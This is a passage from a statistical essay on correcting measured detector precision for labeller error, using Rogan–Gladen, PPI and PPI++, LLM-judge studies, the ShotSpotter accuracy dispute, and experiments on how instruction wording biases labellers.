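As before, let q be the share of flags that are real, and let labellers recognise a share R of the real cases (their sensitivity) and a share S of the false alarms (their specificity). The measured precision M combines the real cases they recognise with the false alarms they mistake for real ones:

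M = qR + (1 − q)(1 − S)

Solving for q gives the true precision:

q = (M + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for precision because precision is the prevalence of real cases among the flags. For the reviewers above, the corrected precision is (0.26 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1), or 10%.

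Suppose labellers with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% measure a precision of 60%. The true precision is 0.55/0.80, or about 69%. To check this, take 2,000 flags, of which 1,375 are real. The labellers recognise about 1,169 of the real cases and wrongly accept about 31 of the 625 false alarms, so they call 1,200 flags real, or 60%.

The same labellers can make one detector look worse than it is and another look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision at which the bias changes direction. The paper studies language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong, but the mathematics is the same. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when q = (1 − S) / (2 − R − S), which is 25% for these labellers. Their labels understate any precision above 25% and overstate any precision below it.

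### Which error rates to use

To estimate R and S, a team needs to compare the ordinary labels with trusted labels for some of the flags. The trusted labels could come from experts who have more time and can check the server logs.

The labeller's error rates must be measured on flagged items, because false alarms are often harder to judge than other non-cases. The model labeller described earlier made 990 mistakes, all among the detector's 1,980 false flags, which raised the measured precision to 66%. Correcting that figure with the labeller's overall specificity of 99% only lowers it to 65%. Correcting it with the labeller's specificity on flagged items, which is 50%, gives the true precision of 31%.

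The ordinary labels must also be collected under the same instructions throughout. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model judge of toxic comments with three prompt set-ups, and both of the judge's error rates changed with the prompt. Instructions that presume the detector is wrong could also shift a labeller's error rates, so a team can't measure those rates under neutral wording and apply them to labels collected under slanted wording.

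The trusted labellers, by contrast, should work from neutral instructions, because the correction can only move the estimate towards their labels. If they share the ordinary labellers' mistakes, R and S will look close to 100% and the correction will change almost nothing.

### How uncertain the corrected estimate is

Suppose experts label 320 randomly chosen flags and find 220 real cases and 100 false alarms. The ordinary labellers had called 187 of the real cases and 5 of the false alarms real, which gives the sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 95% used above. The ordinary labellers also label another 2,000 random flags and call 1,200 of them real.

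The corrected precision of 69% is uncertain for two reasons: another 2,000 flags would give a slightly different M, and another 320 would give slightly different error rates. With n ordinary labels, and with m₁ real cases and m₀ false alarms in the trusted sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[M(1 − M)/n + q²R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − q)²S(1 − S)/m₀] / (R + S − 1)²

Here the 95% interval runs from 64% to 74%. An interval calculated without correcting for the labellers' mistakes would run from 58% to 62% and exclude the true value. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the trusted sample, so even an unlimited number of ordinary labels would reduce the margin of error only from 5.1 points to 4.4.

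The denominator, R + S − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides the sampling error in M by J, so a one-point error becomes 1.25 points when J = 0.8 and 10 points when J = 0.1. When J = 0, the measured precision does not depend on the true precision, so no formula can recover the true precision from it.

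The formula can also return an impossible value when the labeller is weak. If S is 70%, labellers should call at least 30% of flags real, but in a small sample they might call only 27% real, which gives a negative precision. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which makes the result look sensible but adds no information.

A team often needs to know only whether precision exceeds some minimum. Feng and colleagues designed a similar test to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Adapted to precision, the test first converts the minimum true precision into the measured precision expected at that minimum. For the labellers above, a true precision of 60% corresponds to a measured precision of 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 53%. To keep the risk of passing a detector that falls short at 5%, the test then allows for uncertainty in both samples, which raises the pass mark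 to 56.3%. A measured precision of 60% is above this mark, so it supports the claim that true precision is above 60%.

If the team knew R and S exactly, the pass mark would be 54.8%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate them the "oracle gap", and they found it in every practical method they tested. They also warn against using the same trusted labels to choose a judge and to measure its error rates. If a team tries ten prompts and keeps the best, that prompt's result will be partly luck, so the team should measure its error rates on fresh labels.

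### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average error without estimating R and S. In the trusted sample of 320 flags, the experts called 220 real (68.75%) and the ordinary labellers called 192 real (60%), so the ordinary labellers' estimate was 8.75 points too low. They also called 60% of the other 2,000 flags real. Adding 8.75 points to that figure gives 68.75%, the same answer as before.

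The two methods are more closely related than they look. If the trusted sample supplies all the error rates, both equal

trusted share + λ × (ordinary share in the large sample − ordinary share in the trusted sample)

These estimates differ only in λ, which sets how much the large sample can move the estimate. Rogan and Gladen's correction uses λ = 1/J, and PPI uses λ = 1. PPI++, a later version of PPI, uses the λ that minimises the variance. With λ = 0, the team ignores the ordinary labels and uses only the 320 trusted ones.

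The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the labellers above and for weaker ones whose sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. True precision is 69% in both cases.

| Method | λ, good labellers | Margin | λ, weak labellers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen | 1.25 | ±5.1 | 2.50 | ±13.7 |
| PPI | 1 | ±4.2 | 1 | ±6.3 |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | ±3.6 | 0.30 | ±4.8 |
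| Trusted labels only | 0 | ±5.1 | 0 | ±5.1 |

With weak labellers, two of the corrections are worse than throwing away the 2,000 ordinary labels. PPI++ avoids this because it gives the ordinary labels less weight as they become less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve in large samples. It also proves that Rogan and Gladen's correction has a larger variance than plain PPI unless the labeller is perfect.

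But Rogan and Gladen's method has an advantage when the detector's precision changes. Suppose the detector later raises many more false alarms, and the labellers now call only 30% of its flags real. The labellers' sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, and the team reuses its old trusted sample. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives the right precision, 31%. PPI gives 39% and PPI++ gives about 50%, because both assume that the trusted sample has the same mix of real cases and false alarms as the new flags.

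Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan and Gladen's method for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. The choice depends on where the trusted sample comes from. A team measuring the precision of flags it already has can draw the trusted sample from those flags, and should then use PPI++. Rogan and Gladen's method is for teams that have to rely on older trusted labels, and it works only if the labellers' error rates haven't changed since.

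### How the corrections perform with model judges

Researchers test these methods by setting aside most of their human labels. They use the remaining labels to correct the model judge's verdicts and compute a confidence interval, then check the result against the full set of labels. They repeat this with different random samples to measure the interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%.

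Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 trusted labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals for the raw score almost never contained the true value, except where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time throughout. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as trusted labels, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

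Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on newer Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and each trusted sample had 41 to 49 votes. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | from 0% to nearly 100% | not reported |
| Rogan and Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
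| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide spans most of the range from 0 to 1, so its perfect coverage means very little. PPI++ did much better, but 41 to 49 trusted votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the model judges seem to have added nothing.

Lee and colleagues work out how accurate an ordinary labeller must be for Rogan and Gladen's correction to give a better estimate than the trusted labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of ordinary labels. If the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when true precision is 50%, and above about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between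 answers. A team therefore has to measure whether its labeller meets the condition on its own detector's flags.

When trusted labels are scarce, limiting the range of the judge's possible error rates can make the estimate more stable. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find the values of q, R and S that make all the observed labels most probable, but allow R and S to vary only within ranges estimated from the trusted sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to as much as 30%.

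These gains are useful but modest, and they carry a risk of bias. Shen and colleagues show that if a team fixes R and S at wrong values, collecting more labels does not remove the resulting bias. An error in S matters most when few flags are real. At a true precision of 10%, a one-point error in S shifts Rogan and Gladen's estimate nine times as far as a one-point error in R.

### Reusing one set of trusted labels

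Trusted labels are expensive, so a team comparing two detectors may want to measure its labellers' error rates once and use them for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make the comparison badly wrong. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

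| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate trusted samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates more than doubled the raw score's error, and the resulting interval excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

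Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and the interval for that difference. This check would have caught the problem in biology. It was less helpful in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). An interval that includes zero may just mean that the trusted sample was too small to detect a difference.

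Updating a detector can easily cause the same problem, because it changes which false alarms the detector raises. Suppose the new version has the same true precision as the old one, 69%, but its false alarms look more like real cases. The labellers' specificity falls from 95% to 80%, while their sensitivity stays at 85%. Measured precision rises from 60% to 65%. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 69% for the old version and 75% for the new one. The correction therefore increases the false improvement from about five points to about six.

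A fresh trusted sample for each version avoids this. It requires more trusted labels, but Fiedler points out that a team needs some for each version anyway to find out whether sharing is safe.

### When there are no trusted labels

Sometimes nobody can say for certain whether a flag is right, even with more time and evidence. Latent class models treat the true label as hidden and are designed to estimate precision and the labellers' error rates together. One example is Dawid and Skene's method, which needs at least three labellers.

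In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different prevalences. A labelling team could split its flags into two groups, one with high detector scores and one with low, and have the same two labellers read both. Each group gives three independent numbers, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: a precision for each group, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each labeller.

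This works only if each labeller's error rates are the same in both groups. That is doubtful here because a high-scoring false alarm may look more convincing than a low-scoring one. The labellers' errors must also be independent given the true label, which Dawid and Skene's method also assumes.

If labellers share a mistake, the model can be badly wrong and still fit the data perfectly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 flags are real. Of the 700 false alarms, 200 show an agent deleting files with permission given in an earlier conversation that the labellers can't see. Three labellers each label as real 90% of the real cases, 90% of the permitted deletions, and 10% of the other false alarms.

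Their labels look exactly like those of three 90% accurate labellers reading 500 real cases and 500 false alarms. The model therefore estimates precision at 50% (the true value is 30%) and specificity at 90% (the true value is 67%). Adding more labellers who can't see the earlier conversation wouldn't help, because their labels would follow the same pattern. If the labellers instead all missed the same real cases, the estimated precision would be too low.

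Adding the detector as another labeller doesn't help either, because its label would be positive for every flagged item. The team could include unflagged items, but then any mistakes the detector shares with the labellers would make its precision look higher.

Some latent class models allow for errors that occur together, but choosing between these models is difficult. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, the 2019 review mentioned earlier, reports studies in which models with different assumptions about this dependence all fit the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Bayesian versions add outside information, such as expert opinion about a test's accuracy, so their estimates depend partly on that information.

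Even a few trusted labels are better than a more elaborate model. In the example, someone who checked 50 random flags against the earlier conversations would find about ten permitted deletions.

### Setting bounds

A team without trusted labels can still work out the range of precision values consistent with the labels it has. A method by Emerson and colleagues, included in the 2019 review, similarly gives lower and upper bounds for a test's sensitivity and specificity.

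For precision, the range follows from Rogan and Gladen's formula. Suppose the team is confident that its labellers' sensitivity and specificity on flags are both at least a. True precision is lowest if the labellers never miss a real case but accept as many false alarms as the limit allows, which gives (M + a − 1)/a. It is highest if they never accept a false alarm but miss as many real cases as the limit allows, which gives M/a. For a measured precision of 60%, the bounds are:

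| Sensitivity and specificity at least | True precision |
|---|---|
| 95% | 58% to 63% |
| 90% | 56% to 67% |
| 80% | 50% to 75% |
| 70% | 43% to 86% |

These bounds don't require the labellers' errors to be independent, so they hold even if all the labellers make the same mistakes. They leave out sampling error. With 2,000 labels, including it widens the range in the third row to about 47–78%.

The team needs evidence for the minimum other than agreement between labellers. One way to get it is to plant flags with known answers, provided they are as difficult as the real ones. If the team has no good reason to choose 90% over 80%, it should report the wider range. That range may still be enough to act on. For example, a team that would keep any detector with a precision above 40% can keep this one whichever row of the table applies.

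## How a presumption of error changes the measured precision

A labeller's error rates depend partly on how the instructions describe the detector. A presumption instruction is wording that leads labellers to expect the detector to be wrong, or to be right. For example, if a team writes "most of these flags are false alarms", labellers may reject flags they would otherwise have accepted, which lowers the measured precision even though the detector is the same.

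### Five forms of presumption

The sample sentences below are for labellers who read agent transcripts and look for unauthorised actions.

| Form | Against the detector | In favour of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stated error rate | "About 90% of these flags are false alarms." | "About 90% of these flags are correct." |
| Framing of the task | "Find the false positives in this batch." | "Confirm the violations in this batch." |
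| Burden of proof | "Mark a false alarm unless the transcript proves a violation." | "Mark a violation unless the transcript proves that the user allowed the action." |
| One-sided examples | "Here are three flags that turned out to be wrong." | "Here are three flags that turned out to be right." |
| Required reason | "Explain why the detector was wrong to flag this." | "Explain what the agent did wrong." |

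Only the stated error rate is an explicit claim about the detector. The other forms are easy to introduce by accident. A team that wants to reduce false alarms will naturally call the job a "false-positive review", and will probably use the false alarms that users complained about as examples.

Requiring labellers to give a reason for one answer makes that answer more work than the other, as typing corrections did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. It also changes what labellers look for. Someone who has to explain why a flag is wrong will search for an innocent explanation, and a transcript of several hundred steps usually contains something that could pass for one.

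A neutral instruction describes the behaviour without favouring any answer, for example: "Decide whether the agent did anything its user had not authorised. Answer yes, no or unclear."

### A model of the labeller's criterion

Signal detection theory separates two influences on a labeller's answers. Discrimination is how well the labeller can tell real cases from false alarms, and the criterion is how much evidence the labeller requires before calling a flag real.

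In the simplest version, each flag gives the labeller an impression of some strength. The strengths follow a bell curve centred on −1 for false alarms and +1 for real cases. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap, and some false alarms look more suspicious than some real cases. The distance between the centres, d′, measures discrimination and is 2 here. The labeller calls a flag real if the strength of the impression is above the criterion c.

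If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

share of real cases accepted: R = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms accepted: 1 − S = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A presumption instruction changes the labellers' decision criterion, c, but not their ability to discriminate, d′. The table shows the results for a detector with a true precision of 70%, for which the measured precision is 0.7R + 0.3(1 − S), where R is the labellers' sensitivity and S is their specificity. The last two columns assume that labellers' errors are independent.

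| Instructions | Criterion | Real cases accepted | False alarms accepted | Measured precision | Majority of three | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the detector | −0.75 | 96% | 40% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| Presume error | +0.75 | 60% | 4% | 43% | 45% | 64% |

The measured precision varies by 36 points, although the detector and the labellers' ability are the same in every row. Even the neutral estimate is 6 points too low, because out of 1,000 flags the labellers reject 111 real cases and accept 48 false alarms. Labellers who presume error reject 281 real cases and accept 12 false alarms.

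Checking agreement between labellers does not reveal this bias. Agreement is highest under the instructions that favour the detector, where the measured precision is 9 points too high.

The shift of 0.75 is only an illustration, and only an experiment can show how far a particular wording moves people or models. The same shift changes the measured precision more when flags are hard to judge. The measured precision ranges from 63% to 73% if d′ is 4, and from 31% to 81% if d′ is 1.

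A stated error rate plausibly leaves labellers' discrimination unchanged, because it contains no information about any particular transcript. This is less certain for a required reason, which may make labellers read more closely, or for one-sided examples, which may teach them to recognise one kind of false alarm. A team can check using flags with known answers. Labellers who discriminate better accept more real cases and fewer false alarms, while labellers with a higher criterion accept fewer of both. With enough such flags, the correction for label errors recovers the true 70% from any row of the table, provided the team measures the error rates under the same wording.

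### Why more labellers don't remove the shift

Taking a majority vote of three labellers does not remove the effect of the instructions. When all three presume error, the measured precision is 45%, only 2 points higher than with one labeller. Voting removes mistakes that differ from one labeller to the next, but these labellers share the same shift. Voting also raises the neutral estimate, so the gap between the two wordings grows slightly, from 21 points to 22.

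A large enough panel would reach 70% in this model, because each labeller still accepts 60% of the real cases, which is just over half. But eleven labellers would reach only 53%. Real panels would probably do worse, since labellers tend to find the same flags difficult.

If the wording moved the criterion by 1.25 instead, each labeller would accept 40% of the real cases. Voting would then make the estimate worse, lowering it from 28% with one labeller to 25% with three.

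### Counting rules for unclear flags

Instructions can also change the measured precision without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose labellers read 300 flags and find 150 clearly real, 90 clearly false and 60 that they can't decide.

| Unclear flags | Calculation | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 150/300 | 50% |
| Leave out | 150/240 | 62.5% |
| Count as real | 210/300 | 70% |

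Precision measured without the unclear flags describes all 300 flags only if the unclear ones would split between correct and incorrect in the same proportion as the others.

The instruction "Mark a false alarm unless the transcript proves a violation" has the same effect as the first rule. Labellers who follow it record 150 real cases and 150 false alarms, and readers can't tell that 60 of those false alarms were undecided. If labellers can answer "unclear", the team can calculate all three figures.

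### The ShotSpotter dispute

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detector that many American cities have used. Microphones pick up loud bangs, and a program locates them and judges whether they are gunfire. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides within about a minute whether to alert the police. SoundThinking says fewer than 1% of its alerts are false, while some critics say more than 80% are. Much of this gap comes from how each side counts alerts for which the police found no evidence either way.

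The vendor's figure comes from Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the vendor commissioned. It covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and gives a false-positive rate of 0.36%, or roughly 2,400 alerts. The audit counted an alert as false only if a police department reported it as a possible error and the vendor's review then agreed. It counted every undisputed alert as correct. The audit's headline accuracy of 97.69% also accounts for missed shootings and alerts that gave the wrong location, so it doesn't measure precision.

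Edgeworth Analytics checked whether departments that rarely report errors had inflated the result. Removing them, or assuming they reported as often as a department at the 5th or 10th percentile, lowered the accuracy by less than one point. But the check only compares departments with one another, so it can't detect the problem if nearly all of them leave most false alerts unreported.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counts the alerts after which police recorded a crime that probably involved a gun. There were 4,556 of these among 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts for which police recorded no outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

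The inspector general found that police responses "rarely produce documented evidence of a gun-related crime", but did not say that the alerts without such evidence were false. Reading 9.1% as ShotSpotter's precision assumes that they were. Even as a minimum, the figure isn't exact, because some of the 4,556 crimes were illegal gun possession, which doesn't prove that anyone fired the gun.

Police records from Chicago and New York show how much the rule affects measured precision. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the outcomes of 940 alerts in June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. The Chicago report has no unfounded category, but its appendix lists 604 alerts that officers closed as "not bona fide", which can be treated as the clearly false ones for a rough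 comparison.

| Unresolved alerts | Chicago, alerts with a recorded outcome | New York, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 11% | 13% |
| Leave out | 88% | 72% |
| Count as real | 99% | 95% |

The top row resembles the critics' figures, and the bottom row the vendor's. The middle row is no more trustworthy than the others, because it depends on very few alerts and officers may find it easier to confirm a shooting than to show that nothing happened.

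New York's contract built the vendor's default into its performance target. The New York City Comptroller explains that the city divided the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus known missed shootings. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, so it scored 105/135, or 78%, against a target of 90%. An additional 200 alerts, all false, would have raised the score to 305/335, or 91%, enough to meet the target. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) nevertheless called this standard a "90% accuracy rate".

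#### What each side gets right

*Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, by the vendor SoundThinking, argues that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false. The person who fired may have picked up the shell casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. This is a good objection to the critics' presumption that an alert is false when no evidence is found. The New York police similarly told the auditors that some alerts may be confirmed after the first visit, though they don't track how many.

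The vendor also says that the alert, with its audio recording, is evidence of gunfire. The recording can help an independent listener identify the sound, but counting the alert as evidence that the alert was right is incorporation bias.

Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, presents the critics' case using a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a think tank. Hofer puts false-positive rates in major cities above 80% and objects that vendors count an alert as false only when an investigation has shown that there was no gunfire. The objection is fair, since police can rarely prove that nobody fired a gun. But the 80% figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts unconfirmed alerts as false. In New York, 87% of alerts were unconfirmed, but police judged 5% unfounded.

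The same report makes a more useful comparison by applying one standard to both gunshot alerts and calls from the public. In St. Louis, police found evidence of a crime after fewer than 1 in 100 alerts, but after 7.6 in 100 calls. SoundThinking says that the difficulties of collecting evidence apply equally to emergency calls, so those difficulties alone wouldn't explain the gap. But the gap doesn't prove that most alerts are false, because people may be more likely to call about shootings with a victim or a witness, which leave more evidence than shots that only a microphone picked up.

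Police records probably can't show how accurate a gunshot detector is. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, contrasts ShotSpotter's testing with a trial of a similar system called SECURES. The SECURES researchers said that dispatch records and officers' reports could not be used to assess accuracy. They fired guns and set off firecrackers themselves, so they knew what had made each sound. ShotSpotter's own live-fire test did not measure false alerts, and it took place on a quiet night in open areas with unusually many microphones.

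A test with known sounds gives error rates rather than precision, but it would be better evidence than either default. Chicago has stopped using ShotSpotter, and CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026) reports that the city is revising a plan to test gunshot detection again.

### Can sceptical wording offset a tendency to approve?

One defence of sceptical instructions is that reviewers tend to agree with a machine, and the wording only offsets this tendency. The same law review article cites some evidence for this, from research on fingerprint examiners who worked from computer-generated lists of candidates. The lists led them to examine some candidates less thoroughly and could lead them to make more errors.

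But reviewers don't approve everything. According to a company letter that the article cites, ShotSpotter's reviewers rejected 94% of the sounds that the program had classified as gunfire in Chicago over eleven months of 2021. The Associated Press obtained the reviewers' instructions, which list "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" among the factors to consider. That sounds like a high criterion, though experts told the agency that the one-minute limit could push reviewers the other way, towards calling a sound a gunshot. The rejection rate alone can't show where their criterion was, because most of the rejected sounds may really have been something else. (The company has also said that its reviewers agree with the program more than 90% of the time, a figure that may include sounds the program had dismissed.)

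An offset corrects the bias only if it is about the right size. The next table shows the effect of the same sceptical wording, an offset of +0.75, on three groups of labellers with different initial leanings. True precision is again 70% and d′ is 2.

| Labellers' initial criterion | Measured precision, neutral wording | Measured precision, sceptical wording |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 (strong tendency to approve) | 79% | 64% |
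| −0.40 (mild tendency to approve) | 73% | 55% |
| 0 (no tendency) | 64% | 43% |

The wording improves the estimate only for the first group, and still leaves an error of 6 points, down from 9. It makes the estimates for the other two groups much worse. A team that doesn't know its labellers' initial criterion can't tell which row applies to them.

Even a team that knew its labellers' criterion couldn't choose the right offset without already knowing the precision it is trying to measure. In this model, labellers measure a precision of 70% correctly if their criterion is −0.28, but 30% correctly only if it is +0.28. A team worried that labellers tend to approve the detector's verdicts can hide those verdicts instead, which removes one cause of the tendency without pushing labellers in the other direction.

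### Should labellers know the base rate?

Telling labellers the error rate is easier to defend when the stated rate is true. If 70% of flags are real, a labeller who is unsure about a flag should lean towards calling it real, just as a doctor should consider how common a disease is before diagnosing it. Withholding the rate makes individual labels less accurate.

The model supports this. A labeller who believes that a share p of the flags are real, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, should use the criterion

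c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

which is 0 when p is 50%, negative when p is higher and positive when it is lower. Here are the results for labellers who receive different figures about the same detector, whose true precision is 70%:

| Share of flags labellers believe to be real | Criterion | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.10 | 383 | 33% |
| 30% | +0.42 | 221 | 53% |
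| 50% | 0 | 159 | 64% |
| 70% | −0.42 | 139 | 73% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 174 | 85% |

Labellers who know the true rate make the fewest mistakes, 139 per 1,000 compared with 159 for those who assume an even split. A team that uses the labels to decide what to do about each flag should therefore tell labellers the rate, provided the team has good evidence for it.

When a team measures precision, the base rate among the flags is the precision, so any base rate given in the instructions assumes the answer. In the table, a team that assumes 10% measures 33%, and a team that assumes 90% measures 85%. The first may conclude that the detector is poor and the second that it is good, as each expected. The first team could then give its 33% to the next group of labellers as an established rate, and they would measure about 54%. That estimate would still be far too low, and it would look like independent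 support for the view that the detector is often wrong.

Labellers can produce a biased estimate even when they know what share of flags are real. To minimise mistakes, they resolve doubtful flags in favour of the more common answer, so their labels overstate how common it is. If labellers know that 70% of flags are real, they measure a precision of 73% when d′ is 2, and 83% when the flags are harder to judge and d′ is 1.

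It can be hard to find a true rate to give labellers. Someone writing instructions for a new review of ShotSpotter alerts could cite a commissioned audit and say that nearly all of them are correct, or cite a city inspector's report and say that about one in ten is. Although both figures are published, neither is a measured precision.

A team that has good outside evidence about the rate can use it after the labelling. The team collects labels under neutral instructions, reports the result, and then combines it with the outside evidence in a separate calculation. Readers who doubt the outside evidence can leave it out, which they can't do once it has influenced the labels.

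## Experiments on what human labellers are led to expect

No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers told people that most of a detector's flags were wrong and then counted how many flags those people confirmed. The size of the effect on human labellers is therefore unknown.

The closest experiments are indirect tests that varied what people heard about a machine's reliability, how guidelines worded a task, whether people checked a label or produced their own, or how often real cases appeared. In some, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see whether people accepted fewer real cases and also fewer false ones, which is the sign of a higher criterion. The others could show only that the labels changed.

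### Telling people how reliable a machine is

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people two tasks to do at once and an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told each person that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. One experiment ran for two days and another for four.

People who had heard "60%" underrated the aid throughout both experiments, while those who had heard "90%" rated it accurately after the first day. The false figures affected these ratings much more than how people used the aid, which differed little between the groups.

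That is some reason to doubt that a stated error rate would change labels much, but labelling differs from this task. People who work with an aid for days can see when it succeeds and fails, whereas labellers rarely learn which of their labels were right, so they have little evidence to weigh against a false figure in their instructions. A reliability of 60% also means that the aid is usually right, which is a much milder claim than "most of these flags are false alarms".

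Descriptions of a system can affect behaviour at first. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, first asked 53 students how often they expected automated systems to work as intended. The average answer was about 89%. Each student then heard one of two descriptions of a warehouse system, which differed in the company's history, the technology, the amount of testing and the expected performance. Students who heard the favourable description expected the system to work 95% of the time, and those who heard the unfavourable one expected 72%.

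In a second study, 21 students used a simulated tractor with a collision alarm. Some heard that the alarm was a prototype and others that it was proven in industry, although it was equally reliable for everyone. A third study repeated the comparison and included older adults. Mayer and colleagues conclude that expectations changed how much people depended on the system, but the effect faded as people gained experience and began to respond to the errors they saw.

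They also describe an experiment by Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann (2007) that looks more like labelling. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for hidden weapons, with an aid that gave a verdict on each image. Some participants heard that the aid was an "expert" and others that it was a "novice". When the aid was 90% reliable, the description made no difference. When it was 70% reliable, participants at first followed the "expert" more often, both when it reported a weapon and when it didn't, but followed it less after seeing its mistakes.

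This is the best evidence that what people presume about a detector can change how many of its flags they accept. It also suggests that the effect is larger for detectors that are often wrong, whose precision most needs measuring. But "novice" is a vague word. Participants could also see the aid's verdicts, and labellers who can't see them might react differently to a remark about the whole batch.

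*Cry Wolf* (2020) reports a computer security experiment in which 51 people each judged whether 50 intrusion alerts were true or false alarms. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 43 of the 50 were false for the other 26. The task is the right one, but the experiment varied the actual share of false alarms rather than what participants were told about it. To test an instruction that creates a presumption, the researchers could give everyone the same 50 alerts and tell a random half of the participants that most are false.

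In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays, with the same 12 planted AI errors, in several sessions, and varied what the radiologists were told about whether the AI's results would be saved. Replacing that message with one about the AI's error rate would give almost exactly the missing experiment.

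### Wording and examples in the guidelines

A short prompt can change labels even when nobody mentions a detector. Maarten Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), asked crowd workers whether tweets were offensive. Workers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English.

The experiment shows that the labels changed, but not that the workers' criterion for calling a tweet offensive changed, because there was no independent record of which tweets were really offensive. The prompt may well have improved the labels, since a word that is an insult in one dialect can be friendly in another. Unlike a stated error rate, the prompt gave workers relevant information about the tweet they were labelling.

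Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, use the term "guideline bias" for the unintended effects of the wording and examples in annotation guidelines. They examined conversations in which trained assistants asked people about their taste in films. More than half of the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained a form of the word "like". The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening turns, and when they did, 58% of the people replying used it too.

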